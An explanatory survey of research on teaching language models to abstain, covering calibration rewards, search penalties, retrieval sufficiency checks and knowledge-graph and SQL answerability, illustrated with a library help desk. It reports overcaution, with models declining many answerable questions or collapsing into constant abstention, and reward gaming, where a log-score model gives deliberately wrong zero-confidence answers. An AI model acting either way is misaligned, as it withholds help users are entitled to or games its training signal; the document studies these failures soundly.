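A model trained for one threshold can't easily serve a user who needs another. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trains a model to give an answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 loses only 0.04.

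If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second property depends on the penalty. The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, also rewards honesty, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaces the squared term, an honest answer with confidence p earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is below 0 unless p is at least about 65%. A model that is less sure than that scores higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

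Damani and colleagues showed a flaw in the logarithmic score with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws and predicted the next. The model trained with that score soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the RLCR model got 34% of its predictions right. The logarithmic version didn't collapse this way on factual questions, where it got 59.5% right, so the flaw doesn't always matter in practice.

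The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each need facts from two paragraphs. Two-thirds of the examples were missing one or both of those paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

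| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model nearly always gave a confidence above 90%, so its scores were useless for deciding when to abstain. RLCR's scores were informative even on unfamiliar datasets, but their average error there was 0.21, which is too large for a developer to rely on a particular threshold.

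Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for abstaining that fell between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. This is a weak test of abstention rewards, because the model's training hadn't taught it to express confidence as a number.

### A reward for explaining what is missing

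"I don't know" is more useful when it comes with a reason. For example, the answer "the page has no Sunday entry" tells the reader what to look for elsewhere. *Abstain-R1* gives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable problem and adds 0.7 if the explanation is correct. A small language model judges the explanation by comparing it with a reference. Every response in the required format also gets a reward of 1, which the table leaves out.

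| Reward used by | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining on an answerable question | Abstaining on an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Abstain-R1* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation |

The third column of rewards matters most for gaps in a model's own knowledge. If the desk doesn't know when Harbor Street opened, only Wei and colleagues' reward favors admitting this over guessing. *Abstain-R1* gives the admission a lower reward than a wrong answer, so a desk trained this way will probably explain what is missing from a page but guess when it can't recall a fact.

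The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 examples with explanations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from Shi and colleagues, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Their test combines parts of AbstentionBench with more problems from Shi and colleagues.

| Version | Unanswerable declined | Declined with a correct explanation | Answerable declined | Answerable solved |
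|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No reward for explanations | 64.5% | 50.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| No penalty for false abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable examples | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The reward for explanations raised the share of correct explanations by only about five percentage points. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning and the rest of the reinforcement learning. The penalty for false abstention had a larger effect. Without it, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions.

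*Abstain-R1* reports that its method preserves performance on answerable questions, and the full version did solve more of them than the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable examples solved 67.5%, about ten points more than the full version, so learning to abstain reduced the gain in accuracy.

### Charging for searches

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, never train a model to say "I don't know". Their method, MASH (modeling abstention via selective help-seeking), gives the model a search tool and reduces the reward for a right answer each time the model uses it. The reward has the form

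R = c × d(n),

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of searches, and d falls as n rises. The model should therefore search only when its memory is unreliable. Developers can then take the tool away and treat any request to search as an abstention.

For example, suppose one search reduces the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.6, and the desk is right 90% of the time after searching. Searching then earns an average reward of 0.54, so the desk should search whenever its memory is less than 54% likely to be right. If searching led to a right answer only half the time, the threshold would fall to 30%. What we can infer about the model's knowledge from a search request therefore depends on how much searching reduces the reward and how often it leads to a right answer.

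MASH doesn't require sorting questions into known and unknown before training. The 2026 version of *MASH* reports that the method abstained about as well as methods that require this sorting. When the model could search, its accuracy on multi-step questions was 7.6% higher than that of earlier methods for limiting searches.

Models that haven't learned through training how much asking for help lowers their score may ask for other reasons. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models under different score penalties for consulting an expert. At the highest penalty, asking always lowered the expected score, but the models still asked on 20% to 96% of questions. In four of them, introducing a small penalty raised the rate of asking by 12 to 14 percentage points. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, so a request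 carries some information about what a model knows.

A model that requests a search also won't necessarily abstain if the search fails. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that access to search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. The models often searched repeatedly, then answered anyway.

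### Collapse into constant abstention or constant guessing

Training with rewards for abstaining can also stall. If all eight of the desk's replies are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the model gets no signal to try answering, even if it could learn to. The same happens when all eight replies are wrong answers.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed training with a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. They proved that as a model settles on one outcome, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of the others. A model that abstains 99% of the time therefore learns very slowly from its rare right answers.

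The first test used a small neural network in a maze, where the fallback was an easily reached safe square. With a fallback reward of 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it sometimes solved the maze but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 up, it went to the safe square every time. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model learning mathematics with c = 0.4 also ended up abstaining on every training problem.

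Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − c) ln P(right) + c ln[1 − P(wrong)].

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model is right 1% of the time and otherwise abstains. If it doubles its right answers to 2%, its average reward rises by only 0.006, but the new quantity rises by 0.42. In the eight-reply example, the three-valued reward is equivalent to c = 0.5 and gives the right answer three times the advantage of an abstention, while GracefulRL gives it 13 times.

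When trained this way, the language model that had collapsed answered 21% of questions correctly and abstained on 58%. Arora and colleagues also trained a larger model on five values of c at once, stating the level of caution in the prompt. On AIME, a difficult math competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points, so the model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems. On math, GracefulRL also gave more right answers at a given error rate than RLCR with a confidence threshold.

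Caution doesn't always reduce success. In the game Minesweeper, where the fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board, a model trained with c = 0.5 won 77% of its games, compared with 67% for one trained only to win. It also hit a mine in 6% of games instead of 17%.

TruthRL didn't collapse at any of the three rewards Wei and colleagues tried, which correspond to c = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Its model could answer about half of the questions at the start, which probably gave training enough right answers to reinforce. A developer starting with a weak model or very hard questions has more reason to worry about collapse.

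Large commercial models also differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Some of those abstentions may have been justified because the model didn't know the answer, but replacing the correct choice with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only five percentage points on average. The developers haven't published the rewards they used, so the test can't show whether reinforcement learning caused these differences.

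## How can a retrieval system tell that its documents lack the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages in a set of documents and puts them in a language model's prompt. This suits a library's help desk, because staff can correct a web page without retraining the model. But the model has to judge whether the passages contain the answer, and the search results are not a reliable sign of that.

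### From a reader's question to a wrong answer

Suppose a reader asks, "When does Harbor Street close on Sunday?" A typical system works like this:

1. In advance, it splits the library's pages into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It turns the question into a vector and ranks the passages by similarity to it.
3. It gives the model the top few passages, say three.
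4. The model answers or abstains.

When a user asks for Sunday hours, the collection may have no page that lists them. The answer may also be on a page that ranks fourth and so never reaches the model. Or the top passage may be an old notice with last winter's Sunday hours, which looks relevant but is wrong. Even when the model receives the right passage, it can misread it.

Searches often miss necessary passages when an answer depends on several facts. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retrieved three passages for each of 500 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs. The search failed to return the necessary evidence for 204 of them.

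A similarity score doesn't reveal these failures. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

A similarity score is high when the question and the passage are about similar things. If someone asks when Harbor Street closes on Sunday, "Harbor Street closes at five on Sunday" and "Call Harbor Street to ask about Sunday hours" would probably both score well, though only the first answers the question. The search also ranks passages relative to each other, so it returns the best three even if no document covers the subject. A minimum score would exclude a page about passport photos, but probably not a page of weekday hours.

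*UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such near misses by searching Wikipedia for each question and keeping the highest-ranked passage that lacked the answer. One question asks which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme. The answer is *Mahogany*, but the search returned a passage about songs that John Rzeznik wrote for another film.

### The sufficient-context test

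A system can use a second model to judge whether the passages are enough to answer the question, instead of measuring similarity. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that the answer is the right kind of thing for the question, such as a time of day for a closing time.

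Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it on new questions. The passages must contain enough information to settle the question, however. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another passage says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

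Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult examples by hand and compared several automatic raters against those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer matched only 81%, and a live system couldn't use that method because it has no reference answer.

The researchers then used the Gemini rater to study the leading models of 2024. Retrieval made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% without passages to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is expected, since the passages answered many of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

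Abstaining whenever the rater labels the context insufficient would discard many correct answers. The strongest models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model used information learned in training, either for the whole answer or to fill a gap in the passages.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's verdict with the model's confidence in its own answer. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which in this case amounts to

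ln[P(right) / P(wrong)] = a + b × confidence + c × sufficient,

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0 and the weights a, b and c come from labeled examples. Suppose the weights for the help desk are −2, 4 and 1.5, and it answers only if P(right) is at least 75%. With a confidence of 0.7, P(right) is 91% if the passages suffice and 69% if they don't, so the desk answers only in the first case. With a confidence of 0.95, P(right) is 86% even without sufficient passages, so the desk answers from memory.

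For most models and datasets, combining the rater's verdict with the model's confidence gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone, when both methods answered the same share of questions. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B, an open model, on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was surest about. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset where Gemma got only 18% of questions right, the rater's verdict added nothing because the regression gave it a weight of 0.

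### Leaving out one fact at a time

A library that wants to test its own desk needs questions that its documents don't answer. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, describe an open-source program that makes them from any set of documents, without anyone writing questions or answers by hand:

1. A language model breaks each sentence into separate facts.
2. It writes one question and answer for each fact.
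3. The program discards pairs that are too similar to others in wording or meaning.
4. It asks each remaining question after removing that question's own pair from the knowledge base. The search can return only the other pairs.
5. Another model judges whether the system abstained and, if it didn't, whether its answer was correct. People check a sample of these judgments.

For example, the program might remove the fact that the Harbor Street branch closes at four on Saturday and then ask for the Saturday closing time. The search would return weekday hours and other facts about the branch, which are realistic examples of related text that doesn't answer the question.

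As with any deleted fact, another statement may still reveal the answer. If the filter in the third step misses that statement, the program counts a justified answer as a failure.

Foo and colleagues used the method to build PolicyBench, which has 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore. A government help desk should answer only from official documents, so a correct answer from memory counts as a failure to abstain. In one example from the program's documentation, a model correctly names Apollo 17 as the longest Apollo mission without having been given that fact, which Joren and colleagues would count as a good answer.

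### Divide-Then-Align and its four cases

Joren and colleagues also tried fine-tuning an open model on examples with "I don't know" as the target. The fine-tuned model often gave more correct answers than before, but still hallucinated more often than it abstained.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, use labels for both sources of knowledge. They have the model answer each question several times without passages to see whether it knows the answer, and GPT-4o judges whether the retrieved passages contain it. This gives four cases. For each, they build pairs of preferred and rejected responses for direct preference optimization (DPO):

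| Passages contain the answer | Model knows the answer | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer influenced by the passages |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the correct answer |

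In the last case, training discourages even the correct answer, because the model could produce it only by guessing.

The researchers started with three Llama models that others had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. In the tests, two never abstained, and the third declined only 10% of the questions that neither source could answer. This table shows the results after training on 10,000 preference pairs, with false abstention rates calculated from the published scores.

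| Model | Declined when neither source had the answer | Declined when at least one source had it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 17% |

Before training, the smallest model gave 46 right answers and 54 wrong ones per 100 questions. After training, it gave 42 right and 22 wrong, and abstained on 36. The paper counts any answer as wrong if neither source had the correct one. Losing four right answers to avoid 32 wrong ones is a good trade for a library, though 14 of the 36 abstentions were false.

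The share of correct decisions was 64% when the researchers labeled examples by both the passages' contents and the model's own knowledge, which gave four cases. It was 59% when they used only the passages' contents and 46% when they used only the model's knowledge.

Kim and colleagues also consider cases where the passages and the model's memory disagree. They train the model to follow the passages, assuming that documents are more current than memory. They also pair every training question with four kinds of passage: the original, one with a changed answer, an unrelated one and a near miss. The model may therefore need to answer a question in one example and abstain on the same question in another. Their model did better on average than models trained on only some of these situations.

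### Trust-Align and GRACE

Trust-Align, by Song and colleagues (2025), also uses DPO on a large set of preference pairs. It trains models to base their answers on the documents and to decline when the documents don't support an answer. GRACE, the method by Zhao and colleagues, trains for the same behavior using reinforcement learning and about 2,000 annotated questions per dataset.

GRACE gets its training passages from several search programs, so that some near misses are harder to spot than others. For half of the questions, it makes sure that the supporting passages are present. For the other half, it removes them and fills the gap with distracting ones. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or say that the evidence is insufficient. Its reward is

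- 0 for a response in the wrong format
- 0.5 for the right format but the wrong judgment about the evidence
- 1.5 for correctly saying that the evidence is insufficient
- 1.5 + R for correctly saying that it is sufficient, where R measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the references.

This reward favors answering. Suppose the model judges that the passages suffice with probability s. Claiming that they do earns 0.5 + s(1 + R) on average, and claiming that they don't earns 0.5 + (1 − s). The first is higher when

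s > 1 / (2 + R).

If R averages 1, the model should answer whenever the probability that the passages suffice is above one-third. A library that wants its desk to answer only when the evidence is stronger could raise the reward for correctly reporting insufficient evidence.

A model trained with GRACE can also add a best guess from memory after saying that the evidence is insufficient. It might reply, "These pages don't list the library's Sunday hours, but it may close at five." Zhao and colleagues count this as abstaining even if the guess is wrong, so their abstention rates are not directly comparable with those for Divide-Then-Align.

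The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when the search found the evidence, followed by the share declined or flagged when it didn't. QASPER is a set of questions about scientific papers.

| Model and training | QASPER: answered / declined | HotpotQA: answered / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 79% / 42% | 90% / 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the GRACE data | 62% / 67% | 84% / 44% |
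| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74% / 75% | 92% / 66% |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 37% / 61% | 11% / 97% |
| Trust-Align's released 8B model | 10% / 98% | 23% / 89% |

GRACE had the best balance on both datasets, although on HotpotQA it declined only five more unanswerable questions per 100 than the same model did with just a prompt. It did less well with Llama 3.1 8B. Training reduced the share of unanswerable HotpotQA questions that Llama declined from 89% to 45%, though it also raised the share of answerable ones it got right from 27% to 89%.

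The Trust-Align models seem far too cautious, but these scores come from a competitor's test. Zhao and colleagues trained GRACE on questions from the two datasets used in the test, while the released Trust-Align model was not trained on them. The comparison shows that Trust-Align can make a model decline many answerable questions on unfamiliar data, but not that it always does.

### When irrelevant passages suppress what a model knows

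A model given irrelevant passages may decline a question it could have answered without them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measured this for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 Chinese questions. The model declined none of the questions it knew the answers to when it had no passages, but declined 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages. Replacing one of the ten with a relevant passage brought the rate back to 0%.

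The researchers also trained versions of the model on questions paired with passages. The first two results columns in the table show performance when all ten passages are irrelevant. The share of unknown questions that the model declined to answer is calculated from the paper's other figures. The last column shows the share of correct responses when one of the ten passages is relevant.

| Training | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Correct with one relevant passage |
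|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% | 86% |
| R-Tuning, without passages | 68% | 76% | 83% |
| Irrelevant passages; answer only if known | 27% | 58% | 79% |
| Relevant and irrelevant passages; always answer | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Both of the previous two sets | 2% | 10% | 83% |

The untrained model declined known and unknown questions at almost the same rate, so its abstentions were almost no guide to what it knew. R-Tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it gets wrong from memory, made it decline far more of both. Training with irrelevant passages separated known from unknown questions most clearly, but it also produced the lowest score when a relevant passage was available, apparently because the model had learned to rely on its memory even when the passages could help.

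The paper's remedy uses measures of the model's uncertainty to decide when to abstain, rather than relying on the model to decide. The system first has the model answer several times without passages. If the answers agree well enough, it keeps the answer from memory. Otherwise, it checks how much the passages change the model's uncertainty, and it abstains only if neither source seems to help. When the model trained on irrelevant passages was given ten of them, this method cut false abstention to 18%, from 46% with a single confidence threshold, and raised overall accuracy from 67% to 73%. The method takes many more model calls per question, and it suits only developers who are willing to let the model answer from memory.

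### A relevant passage with the wrong answer

An outdated notice of Sunday hours passes the sufficient-context test, because Joren and colleagues' definition allows the answer in the passages to be wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested how small models respond to passages with wrong answers. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixed the altered passage with four near misses. One altered passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You".

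Three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When all five passages lacked the answer, the models gave an answer at most 1% of the time. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the questions. They repeated the planted answer in 63% of those cases and gave the correct answer in 3%.

Setiawan then tried three ways to make the models more careful. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly when given good passages and the same instruction to abstain.

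| Method | Answered despite the altered passage | Correct answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Reason step by step about whether the passages suffice | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if a confident answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

Reasoning helped little because the passages contained enough information for an answer. Comparing the passages with the models' memory caught more of the altered ones, but it also rejected many correct ones because that memory was often wrong. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly.

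That low figure also makes the test a somewhat unfair measure of judgment. A person who had never heard of Tami Lynn would have no reason to doubt a well-written passage about Anne Archer. A library is more likely to solve this problem by removing old notices, showing the model each page's date or checking whether several pages agree. Setiawan's results don't cover the strongest models, which know more and might notice more errors.

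### Knowing why the documents fall short

The help desk should respond differently to different problems. If the pages give no Sunday hours, it can suggest calling the branch. If two pages disagree, it should say so. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, test whether models can tell such problems apart. They started with questions that leading models answered correctly, then had language models damage the question or the passages in one of 176 ways. The resulting defects fall into six categories:

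- ambiguity
- contradiction
- missing information
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income
- a request for an opinion or prediction

A refusal counts as correct only if the model chooses the right category. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with a single passage, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. Letting Claude reason for longer improved its score on such refusals by less than one percentage point.

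The models often declined to answer the defective questions that these scores count as failures, but gave the wrong reason, usually "missing information". Real cases of missing information, like the Sunday-hours problem, were among the easiest. The multi-document score also has a ceiling below 100%, because a human expert accepted only 88% of a sample of those test items.

The benchmark also includes slightly damaged questions that a careful reader could still answer. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the questions it should have, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones.

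### Agents that keep searching

When its passages lack the answer, a system that can run more than one search can also search again. This helps if the first search missed the right page, but not if the answer doesn't exist.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that search makes models worse at abstaining. It also varied the number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed. Accuracy on answerable questions rose most with the first search and stopped improving after about seven. Abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse as the limit rose to 19.

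One likely reason is that documents rarely state that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer. When all the relevant evidence for a question suggested this, six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When all of it seemed to support an answer, they abstained 16% to 20% of the time. The two groups contained different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

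The unanswerable questions in this test were about the future, rested on false premises or left out necessary context. None were about ordinary facts missing from a collection, such as Sunday hours. A second search is often reasonable for those facts, but the system needs a rule for when to stop.

Showing the models a few examples of good abstention in the prompt raised their abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. When the researchers expanded the collection with documents saying that certain questions had no answer, the abstention rate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents below ordinary pages on the same subjects.

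## How do systems built on databases detect a missing fact or category?

A search over documents nearly always returns some passages, but a database query can return nothing. That makes missing information easier to notice, provided the system has written the right query.

Suppose the library's help desk runs on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links such as "Harbor Street → Saturday closing time → 4 p.m." To answer "When does Harbor Street close on Saturday?", a typical system works like this:

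1. It matches "Harbor Street" to an entity in the graph.
2. It looks for relations (kinds of link) and types of entity that fit the question, such as "Saturday closing time".
3. It combines them into a formal query: find every x that "Saturday closing time" links to Harbor Street.
4. It runs the query and returns the result.

Patidar and colleagues define answerability by the last two steps. A question q is answerable for a knowledge base G if

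- q has a valid query l, which runs on G without an error, and
- l returns a non-empty set of answers.

If either condition fails, the question is unanswerable. The correct response depends on which one fails:

| Missing element | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "When does Harbor Street close on Sunday?" The graph has Sunday hours only for other branches. | Write the query, find nothing and report "no answer" |
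| Entity | "When does Mill Lane close on Saturday?" The branch opened last week and isn't in the graph. | Report that no query is possible |
| Relation | "Who designed the Harbor Street building?" The graph has no link from buildings to architects. | Report that no query is possible |
| Type | "Which telescopes can I borrow?" The graph has no category for equipment. | Report that no query is possible |

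The missing entity can also be the answer, rather than something named in the question. "Who manages Harbor Street?" translates into a valid query, but the query returns nothing if the new manager isn't in the graph yet.

Under this definition, every empty result counts as missing knowledge, so a desk that follows it would abstain unnecessarily where the records are complete and an empty result means "none".

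### GrailQAbility and its deletions

To test systems on such gaps, Patidar and colleagues built GrailQAbility from GrailQA, a collection of answerable questions about Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. They deleted types first, then relations, entities and facts. They used this order because removing a type also removes its relations and any entity that has no other type, and removing a relation removes all its facts. They gave obscure elements a higher chance of deletion, since real databases are more likely to lack them.

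A program tracked how the deletions affected each question. A question with seven answers, for example, stayed answerable until the deletions had broken the path to all seven. The researchers stopped the deletions when 33% of the questions were unanswerable. These were split almost equally among the four kinds of deletion. The finished dataset has 50,507 questions.

Researchers tested three systems from 2021 and 2022, which used much smaller language models than current ones. RnG-KBQA follows links from the entities in a question to find candidate queries, then has a language model write the final query. ReTraCk gives its model relevant relations and types instead of candidate queries, and TIARA gives its model all three. The researchers tried training each system on unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones, and tried using thresholds to reject low-scoring matches and queries.

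The table gives exact match, the share of questions for which a system either wrote the reference query or correctly reported that no query was possible. In each cell, the first figure is for unanswerable questions and the second is for answerable ones.

| System | Trained on answerable questions only | Trained on both kinds | Trained on both kinds, with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 5.7% / 74.2% | 59.4% / 72.6% | 67.2% / 68.1% |
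| ReTraCk | 27.1% / 62.4% | 54.7% / 57.3% | 55.5% / 57.1% |
| TIARA | 9.0% / 79.2% | 52.3% / 78.3% | 69.8% / 74.0% |

Training on unanswerable questions greatly improved RnG-KBQA and lowered its score on answerable ones by only 1.6 points. Adding thresholds had mixed results, raising TIARA's score over all questions from 69.7% to 72.6% but slightly lowering RnG-KBQA's.

ReTraCk did best without unanswerable training examples because it returned an empty query when its original query failed to run. RnG-KBQA fell back on its top-ranked candidate or on the query from the most similar training question, so it almost always produced a query.

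### Right for the wrong reason

After training on both answerable and unanswerable questions, RnG-KBQA returned no answer for 86.4% of the unanswerable ones, but its exact match was only 59.4%. When it returned no answer without an exact match, it had either written a wrong query that found nothing or misjudged whether a query was possible.

For example, the desk might answer the question about Sunday closing time by looking up Sunday events at Harbor Street. If it finds none, it reports "no answer", which happens to be correct. But once the library schedules a Sunday concert, the same query will return the concert as the answer.

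This problem was worst for missing facts. ReTraCk with thresholds returned no answer for 76.4% of these questions but wrote the correct query for only 10.8%, usually reporting instead that no query was possible. A librarian who trusted that report might add a new field for Sunday hours when the database already has one that is missing only its value.

Systems also replaced missing relations with similar ones. One question asked which football leagues belong to the same league system as the Highland Football League, and it originally had seven answers. After the researchers deleted the relevant relation, a system looked for leagues that play the same sport instead and returned 152. RnG-KBQA sometimes made up a relation name. A made-up name is easy to catch because it isn't in the schema, whereas a query with a real but unsuitable relation runs normally.

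### Deletions that were not in the training data

TIARA with thresholds scored 78.7% on unanswerable questions whose missing elements had also been missing in training questions, and 62.0% when at least one missing element was new. The graph was the same in training and testing, so a system could learn that particular relations were gone. A system that checked whether each relation existed should do equally well on both groups. The drop suggests that TIARA had partly learned which specific elements were missing.

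Questions that mix familiar and missing elements were especially difficult. If the desk's training data has answerable questions about branch managers, "What is the phone number of Harbor Street's manager?" combines a familiar relation with a missing one, while a question about the building's architect might involve nothing familiar. On missing relations and types that were new, RnG-KBQA with thresholds scored 86.7% when the rest of the question was also unfamiliar, but 71.0% when part of the rest had appeared in answerable training questions. The familiar part apparently made the system more likely to write a query. This matters in practice because readers probably ask about a missing detail of something familiar more often than about something wholly unfamiliar.

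### RetinaQA

Many systems find a query by following a path through the graph, and a missing fact breaks that path. *RetinaQA* (Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam, 2024) addresses this by generating candidate queries in two ways. It follows links from the entities in the question, as RnG-KBQA does. It also writes a sketch, which is a query with blanks for the entities, relations and types, and fills the blanks from the schema. For the Sunday question, the sketch can lead to the right query even if the graph has no Sunday hours for Harbor Street.

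RetinaQA then scores how well each candidate matches the question. If the best score is below a threshold, it reports that no query is possible. Otherwise it runs the best query, and an empty result means "no answer".

Faldu and colleagues compared it with three other systems, all using thresholds and trained on both kinds of question. These are the exact-match scores. TIARA's scores differ from the earlier ones because Faldu and colleagues reran it with their own setup.

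| System | Answerable | Unanswerable | Missing fact | Missing relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 68.1% | 67.2% | 32.5% | 85.5% |
| TIARA | 67.0% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 72.4% |
| Pangu | 71.6% | 55.0% | 1.0% | 78.4% |
| RetinaQA | 75.2% | 82.1% | 76.1% | 81.9% |

RetinaQA's advantage came mainly from questions with missing facts. Pangu builds its queries by following existing links, so it almost never found the right query for these questions, yet it returned no answer for about 70% of them.

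Much of RetinaQA's improvement seems to come from its design. Even when trained only on answerable questions, it scored 71.2% on unanswerable ones, although the researchers had used some unanswerable questions to set its threshold. When trained on both kinds of question, it scored 89.9% for familiar deletions but only 75.2% for new ones, a drop almost as large as TIARA's.

### Unanswerable questions in text-to-SQL

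Text-to-SQL systems turn ordinary questions into SQL, the language most organizations use to query their data tables. Research on these systems uses a slightly different definition of answerability. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as unanswerable if no SQL query correctly answers it, and as ambiguous if two or more non-equivalent queries do.

Under this definition, the Sunday question is answerable even if the cell for Sunday hours is blank, because a correct query exists. Text-to-SQL tests therefore mostly cover missing columns, tables and definitions, and provide little evidence about whether systems detect missing facts.

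Current language models often overlook such gaps unless someone warns them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions they came from. The flaws include ambiguity, contradictions and missing parts of the schema. The models received three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Flaws detected | Sound questions that got a query |
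|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for the question | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate without a warning, at 49.2%. The last instruction is false for the sound questions, so it partly tests whether models will contradict the user. Many didn't, and Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, wrote queries for only 0.4% of the sound questions. The mild warning is the more useful result for a developer, since it more than doubled detection and lost about eight sound questions per 100.

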